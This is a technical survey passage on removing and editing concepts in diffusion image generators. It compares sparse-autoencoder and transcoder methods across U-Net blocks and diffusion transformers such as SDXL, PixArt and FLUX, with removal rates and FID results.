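Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, removed concepts through two blocks in the expanding half of Stable Diffusion 1.5, using up.1.1 for objects and up.1.2 for styles. They chose these blocks by experiment, after earlier studies had found that different cross-attention blocks specialise in styles or objects. Both blocks work on a 16 by 16 grid, one level finer than the bottleneck, and belong to the expanding stage from which Kim and colleagues best recognised pet breeds. *SAeUron* reports no removal rates for the bottleneck.

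Their autoencoders were trained on activations from all 50 generation steps. To find the features for a concept, the method compares each feature's share of the total strength with and without the concept in the prompt, at every timestep. RIEBench later used nearly the same score. During generation, the method multiplies the selected features' strengths by a negative number, which pushes the activation away from the concept instead of just removing the concept. About two features were enough to recognise an object at most timesteps.

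They tested the method on a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects, using a version of Stable Diffusion that the benchmark's designers had fine-tuned on those styles and objects. After removing a concept, they used classifiers to check whether each picture still showed it and whether other concepts remained recognisable.

| Removed concept | Removal rate | Others of the same kind still recognised | Concepts of the other kind still recognised |
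|---|---|---|---|
| Styles, through up.1.2 | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Objects, through up.1.1 | 84.2% | 90.1% | 76.8% |

Removing a style had few side effects. Removing an object had more, since the classifier no longer recognised the intended style in nearly a quarter of the pictures. SalUn, a competing method that fine-tunes selected weights, removed slightly more objects (86.9%) and preserved styles almost perfectly (99.6%), but it removed fewer styles (86.3%).

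The test suits the autoencoders because their training prompts included the same objects and styles, though in different sentences. Cywiński and Deja report lower accuracy for concepts missing from the training data. Removal rates dropped only slightly with adversarial prompts designed to bring the removed concept back.

### Letting the score choose the block

The later *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) considered the bottleneck, mid.0, as a candidate block but never picked it. The method starts from the four autoencoders that Surkov and colleagues published. For each concept, it scores features by comparing their strengths for prompts with and without the concept, then picks the block that contains the highest-scoring feature. In both SDXL Turbo and SDXL, this was down.2.1 for nudity, churches and parachutes, and up.0.1 for Van Gogh's style.

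The method then changes the block's weights so that it no longer needs the autoencoder during generation:

1. Record the inputs and outputs of the chosen block for 50 prompts that name the concept.
2. Multiply the strengths of the concept's features by a negative factor, between −5 and −9 in SDXL Turbo for the highest-scoring feature and closer to zero for the others.
3. Decode the changed strengths and add them to the block's input, which gives the output the block should have produced.
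4. Train the block to produce this output, and to keep its original output for unrelated prompts.

The table shows the share of pictures in which a detector no longer found the concept, even though the prompt included it. The first three columns of percentages are for SDXL Turbo with four steps, and the last is for SDXL with 30 steps.

| Concept | Block | Unmodified | *SAeUron* | *Concept Acupuncturist* | *Concept Acupuncturist*, SDXL |
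|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | down.2.1 | 11.6% | 24.8% | 97.6% | 99.2% |
| Van Gogh's style | up.0.1 | 7.7% | 29.0% | 62.5% | 93.6% |
| Church | down.2.1 | 0.8% | 20.0% | 70.4% | 64.0% |
| Parachute | down.2.1 | 2.0% | 17.6% | 46.0% | 100.0% |

Changing one block outside the bottleneck is therefore often enough to remove a concept. But like the count in RIEBench, the score measures how active a feature is, and Xiahou and colleagues did not try to remove the same concepts through mid.0. The choice of block also depends on the comparison. RIEBench used almost the same formula but rarely selected down.2.1, perhaps because it compared outlined regions in two similar pictures with mostly the same composition.

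The number of features also mattered. Suppressing one feature at down.2.1 removed nudity, but suppressing any one of the five most active features for churches did not remove the church. Xiahou and colleagues suggest this is because a church has several distinct parts, such as walls and spires, each with its own features.

Damage to unrelated pictures was moderate in SDXL Turbo. The average FID between the modified and original models' pictures was 30.5 for *Concept Acupuncturist* and 27.8 for *SAeUron*. Removing nudity sometimes removed the person too, and removing the parachute sometimes left parts of its fabric. With only one generation step, removing Van Gogh's style could also change the main subject.

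The low scores for *SAeUron* come from a rival team's reimplementation on a model it was not designed for. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, where Xiahou and colleagues used Cywiński and Deja's autoencoders for both methods, *SAeUron* removed slightly more than *Concept Acupuncturist* (97.4% against 95.4% on average), but its FID was 267, against 82. Since the autoencoders are the same, the difference in damage must come from how the methods use the features and how strongly they suppress them. The damage also fits Cassano and colleagues' finding that editing through such features often produces unusual activations.

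Working with separate blocks helps when removing two concepts. Nudity and Van Gogh's style are in different blocks, so Xiahou and colleagues could combine the two modified blocks without further training. The removal rates stayed at 98.4% and 92.8%. Churches and parachutes share a block, and removing both in sequence lowered the removal rate for churches from 80% to 64%. In both cases, the FID rose by roughly 9 to 19 points.

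When given adversarial prompts for nudity, the modified SDXL Turbo produced nudity in 8.6% of cases on average, compared with 30.6% for the original model and 11.4% for *SAeUron*. ConceptPrune, which deletes individual neurons, had the lowest rate, 2.8%.

### One dictionary for all four blocks

With a separate dictionary for each block, one can't tell whether a horse feature at down.2.1 and another at mid.0 represent the same thing. *SharedSAE* uses a single dictionary of 10,240 features for the same four blocks of SDXL and all 50 steps. Before encoding, a small learned adapter for each block compensates for differences between blocks, and a learned offset does the same for timesteps. This dictionary also describes mid.0 worst, leaving 46% of the variance unexplained there, compared with 36% to 40% in the other three blocks.

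The shared dictionary let the researchers track how each concept's activity is divided among the blocks. For most concepts, the largest share was at down.2.1, but this share generally fell during generation while those of mid.0 and up.0.1 grew. The bottleneck's share is thus largest late in generation, when changes there have the least influence on the picture. If the same holds in other models, it would help explain why a feature can be active at mid.0 without giving much control.

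To remove a concept, the method suppresses ten features per block throughout generation. In a test with 142 prompts, a nudity detector flagged 59 of the original pictures and one edited picture, in which a foot was still visible. With the best of the five competing methods, 16 pictures were still flagged. In a larger set of prompts, the detector flagged 139 original pictures, and one of them was still flagged after the edit.

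The detector also counts bellies, armpits and feet, and bellies were the most frequent detection in the original pictures of the 142-prompt test. So the drop from 59 to 1 includes much more than nudity in the usual sense. A picture in which the person has disappeared would also pass the test. The paper doesn't report how well unrelated content is preserved, so its result is hard to compare with those of *SAeUron* and *Concept Acupuncturist*.

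Its examples show some side effects. Suppressing a horse or a motorcycle could produce a person in its place, often with the original outline, probably because the layout was already settled. Removing a green truck left the green behind, and it spread into the background. Styles were harder to remove than objects. Suppressing 50 features per block instead of 10 weakened styles such as cyberpunk and watercolour but didn't fully remove them.

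One feature at mid.0 was among the ten strongest for cats, dogs and horses, and it was active on the animal's body regardless of species. This matches the coarse shapes that Kim and colleagues found at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Such a feature is useful for understanding the model but a poor target for removing only horses, because suppressing it can affect the other animals too.

*SharedSAE* edits all four blocks together and gives no removal rates for single blocks, so the bottleneck's contribution to the result is unknown. Repeating the nudity test with one block left out at a time would measure that contribution, and the existing dictionary would be enough.

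## Image generators without a U-Net bottleneck

The bottleneck is an obvious layer to study in a U-Net because the grid is coarsest there. A diffusion transformer has no such layer. It cuts the noisy code into small square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and passes the tokens through a stack of blocks of equal width. *Attention Geometry* (2026) describes a typical example, SiT-XL/2. An image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a 32 by 32 code. The model divides this code into 2 by 2 patches, which gives 256 tokens in every block.

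In each block, self-attention mixes information between the tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token instead of replacing it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

The FLUX.1 models, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, have 57 blocks. In the first 19, image tokens and text tokens have separate weights and interact only through attention. The other 38 blocks process both kinds of token together. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 image tokens of 3,072 numbers each. Every block therefore represents the image with 3.1 million numbers, four times as many as the picture itself contains.

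Open text-to-image models have largely moved from U-Nets to transformers. Stable Diffusion used a U-Net up to SDXL, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium is a stack of 24 transformer blocks, and FLUX.1, PixArt and SANA are transformers too. Companies often don't publish the architectures of their commercial generators, so it is harder to tell how many of those have switched.

The main h-space editing methods use a layer specific to U-Nets, and *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) describes the methods as limited to that architecture. However, one can add a vector to any layer, train a sparse autoencoder on its activations or compute its Jacobian.

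### Giving the autoencoder the timestep

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained a top-k autoencoder on each of the 28 blocks of PixArt. Activations look different at different noise levels, so TIDE adjusts each activation $x$ before encoding it:

$$x_{\text{mod}}=x\,\big(1+\text{scale}(t)\big)+\text{shift}(t)$$

A small network computes the scale and shift from the timestep. Suppose one number in the activation averages 10 with a spread of 4 early in generation, and 2 with a spread of 1 later. An early scale of −0.75 and shift of −0.5 give the early values an average of 2 and a spread of 1, so the same encoder weights can handle both.

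The table shows the average results over the 28 blocks. "Sampled" means that training used a random sixteenth of each picture's tokens.

| Autoencoder | Squared error, training | Squared error, new pictures | Cosine similarity, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0033 | 0.0123 | 0.935 |
| Plain, sampled | 0.0025 | 0.0126 | 0.962 |
| TIDE | 0.0031 | 0.0102 | 0.944 |
| TIDE, sampled | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.964 |

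Using the timestep reduces the error on new pictures by almost a fifth, but most of the gain in cosine similarity comes from sampling tokens. The codes are not very sparse. If 5% of the 73,728 features are active, as the paper's settings suggest, each token uses about 3,700 features, compared with 10 to 160 in most of the U-Net experiments.

To edit a picture, Huang and colleagues change feature strengths in the second-to-last block and then restore the activation's original length. Erasing the strongest features removed the Rococo ornament from a house, and strengthening features from a target image made a boy look gradually older. They support these edits with only a few example pictures and acknowledge that complex scenes remain difficult. They also report a drop in unsafe pictures from 17.80% to 0.64%, but the baseline for that test is Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has a U-Net.

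In the version published in 2026, Huang and colleagues also replaced a block's activations with TIDE's reconstruction and measured the change in FID. It rose by 3.19 at block 4, 1.62 at block 10, 0.34 at block 27 and 0.04 at block 28, the last. They infer that later blocks carry richer meaning. A simpler explanation is that an error in an early block passes through many more blocks, which can amplify it. At block 27, a plain autoencoder raised FID by only 0.04, compared with TIDE's 0.34, so the timestep adjustment doesn't always help.

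### Dictionary learning on FLUX

In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to FLUX.1 Schnell, a version of FLUX.1 that can generate an image in one step. More than 99% of the features in their first autoencoders were dead, even though these autoencoders could explain over 60% of the variance. The surviving features all described the few dozen directions that account for most of the variance in FLUX's residual stream.

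To fix this, they whitened the activations, expressing each one in principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 100 and another of 1. Without whitening, a 10% error in the first adds 10,000 times as much to the squared error as a 10% error in the second, so training does little to reduce errors in the second. With whitening, the share of dead features fell below 30%.

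They trained autoencoders at four places in the network but tested interpretability only at block 18 of the first part, which they chose because it is about halfway through the model's parameters. A vision-language model described what the images that most activated a feature had in common, then judged whether other images fitted the description. The autoencoder's features scored better than individual MLP neurons. A dictionary made of activations from the training data scored about as well as the autoencoder, but its entries mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's features represented more concrete things such as hats and faces. These results show that block 18 has interpretable features, but not whether it has more of them than other blocks.

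Adding a feature to part of the picture often had the expected effect, as long as the prompt was already related to the feature. For example, an anime feature changed pictures for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues added features during the first five of seven steps, because adding them at all seven caused artefacts. Subtracting features removed only small details.

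Surkov and colleagues also chose layer 18 of FLUX Schnell, but for a different reason. Its activations were larger than those of other layers, and it was influential in all their tests, which involved deleting layers, swapping activations and adding vectors. Blocks of the same width can therefore differ in importance. If they count from zero, layer 18 is the last block before image and text tokens start to share weights.

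Their autoencoder has 12,288 features, 20 of them active at a time, and was trained on what the layer adds to the image tokens. The features were learned from one-step generation but also changed images in four-step Schnell and 25-step FLUX.1 Dev. However, they added each feature to the output of every layer from 18 onwards, so their examples don't show how well editing layer 18 alone would work.

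### Measuring edits with a single feature

In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a larger scale. They trained 150 autoencoders on five layers each of two one-step transformers, SANA-Sprint and Nitro-1-PixArt. To find a feature for "red dress", they took the 64 image patches that most activate each feature and averaged the patches' vectors in SigLIP 2, an image-and-text model similar to CLIP. They then subtracted the vector for "dress" from the vector for "red dress" and picked the feature whose average was closest to the result. The subtraction keeps the search from returning a feature for dresses in general.

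For 1,000 edits, such as turning a table into wood, they added the chosen feature inside the object's outline and measured how much closer that region came to the description. The reference direction was the difference between the activations for the original prompt and those for a prompt describing the edited scene, which requires generating the target picture too. With the best autoencoder for each model, a single feature achieved 86% of the reference's gain on SANA-Sprint and 78% on Nitro-1-PixArt. Features from SANA-Sprint also achieved 86% of the gain in the multi-step SANA model.

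These figures are somewhat optimistic because Xu and colleagues picked the highest-scoring strength for each picture. They also tested steering only at the middle layer, so their results don't show where in a transformer edits work best.

Again, good reconstruction did not reliably indicate a useful dictionary. In Nitro-1-PixArt, one autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance at layer 2 while using only 1.5% of its features.

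### Tracing features from block to block

A sparse autoencoder finds features in one layer but doesn't show how earlier layers produced them. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) use transcoders to find out how. A transcoder is built like a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of reconstructing a single activation, so its features can replace the MLP's computation. They trained separate transcoders for image and text tokens in FLUX.1 Schnell and gave them the timestep, as TIDE does.

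To explain why a feature is active at one position and step, they proceed as follows:

1. Run the model once and record its activations, attention weights and normalisation factors.
2. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors, and replace each MLP with its transcoder plus the transcoder's recorded error. The result for this input stays the same.
3. Compute the contribution of each earlier feature. With the attention and normalisation frozen, it is simply the feature's strength multiplied by a fixed weight.
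4. Repeat the calculation for the most important contributors, then remove the weak connections.

For example, the model tends to make a stop sign red even when the prompt asks for a white one. Suppose a text feature for "stop sign" has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5 on the image feature for red, while a text feature for "white" has strength 3 and a weight of −0.4. They contribute 2 and −1.2, so the red feature receives 0.8 and becomes active. Without the stop-sign feature, it would receive −1.2 and stay off. These numbers are invented, but the traced graph has the same pattern of opposing signals.

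To test whether such circuits affect the picture, Mazur and colleagues multiplied the strengths of selected features by −80. All but one of the edits in the table suppress the red feature and three others, so the number of suppressed features can't explain the differences between those four edits. Each row covers 240 pictures from eight prompts, and the person who labelled them didn't know which edit had produced each picture.

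| Features suppressed | Requested colour appears | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus three most specific to the prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus three often active together with red | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus three from the traced circuit | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The traced features worked clearly better than the red feature alone. Compared with features that are often active together with red, they destroyed fewer objects, but their lead on colour is not statistically significant. Of the 33 objects they destroyed, 30 were blue strawberries, probably because a strawberry is hard to recognise without its red features. In a similar comparison on FLUX.1 Dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, judged by a vision-language model, the traced features produced the requested colour in 81.9%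 and 65.7% of cases, against 62.7% and 41.4% for features often active together with red.

Another experiment tested whether changing features could turn dogs into cats. The graph for a cat feature contained a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and inhibits cat features. Inverting this text feature alone produced no cats in 36 pictures, and suppressing the dog features alone produced one. Doing both produced 13, even with weaker suppression of the dog features.

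Text tokens supplied 89.9% of the traced contributions to image features at the first of four steps but 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the pictures, but suppressing them during the last two never did. This fits the finding by Tinaz and colleagues that layout edits in a U-Net must be made early.

The interventions are good evidence that the chosen features influence the picture, but weaker evidence that a graph captures the whole mechanism. For image features, earlier features account for only 46% of the traced signal, and errors for another 30%. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why one token attends to another. The researchers found their examples by inspecting about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so the success rate for an arbitrary feature could be much lower.

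### Whether the feature space is Euclidean

Park and colleagues expected their pullback method to work on any diffusion model whose features have a Euclidean metric, but they left open whether transformer features have one. Nobody appears to have published a direct test on a diffusion transformer.

The most closely related work addresses other questions. According to *Attention Geometry*, ordinary attention in SiT-XL/2 probably does not produce a Riemannian geometry by itself, because nothing in it forces every step to have a positive length. Standard diffusion transformers fail on features from image encoders such as DINO, and *Learning on the Manifold* (2026) attributes this to Euclidean training, which follows paths away from realistic features. Training along geodesics solved the problem, but those geodesics are in the space where the transformer generates, not in its own layers. *Task-Induced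 Riemannian Metrics for Vision Transformer Feature Spaces* (2026) gives transformer features a metric that varies from point to point, but in networks that analyse images rather than generate them.

The dead features in FLUX suggest that plain Euclidean distance would be a poor choice for that model. A few dozen directions would dominate it, and most of the autoencoder's features stayed active only after whitening had put all directions on the same scale. Whitened distance may not be right either. One could compute the strongest pullback directions with and without whitening, then count the distinct, nameable edits each set produces at the same LPIPS distance from the original image.

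In one respect, a transformer suits the pullback metric better than a U-Net, whose skip connections carry changes that the metric misses. In a plain diffusion transformer, the noisy image reaches later blocks only through the tokens. A metric computed from all the image and text tokens at one block therefore misses no change to the image that could affect the output, because a change that leaves those tokens the same can't reach the later blocks.

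Other geometric methods, such as the spacetime distances of Karczewski and colleagues, do not require choosing a layer. *Exploring Low-Dimensional Subspaces in Diffusion Models for Controllable Image Editing* (2024) takes editing directions from the Jacobian of the predicted clean image with respect to $x_t$.

### What depends on the U-Net

The swapping experiments depend most clearly on the U-Net bottleneck. When Jeong and colleagues swapped bottleneck activations between faces, colour mostly did not transfer because it bypassed the bottleneck through the skip connections. In a plain transformer, swapping all the tokens at one block would replace everything the later blocks receive about the picture, including colour. It also could not cause the mismatch between bottleneck and skip features that distorted the swapped faces.

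The noise-averaging explanation also depends on a coarse grid. A token in SiT-XL/2 covers only four positions of the code. Plain averaging over these would reduce the noise by a factor of 2, compared with 8 for a cell in Stable Diffusion's bottleneck. Any further averaging must come from attention between tokens.

Semantic directions don't depend on either property. The activation differences that Xu and colleagues used as a reference are similar to the mean differences that Haas and colleagues found in h-space, and on SANA-Sprint, edits made with them matched the description as well as a new prompt did. *FluxSpace* (2024) also reports edits of individual attributes in FLUX.1 Dev. Sparse features also transfer, including their use at step counts other than the one they were trained on. Pullback distances can be computed for any differentiable layer, but no one has yet tested whether those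 from a transformer's hidden layers give useful edits.
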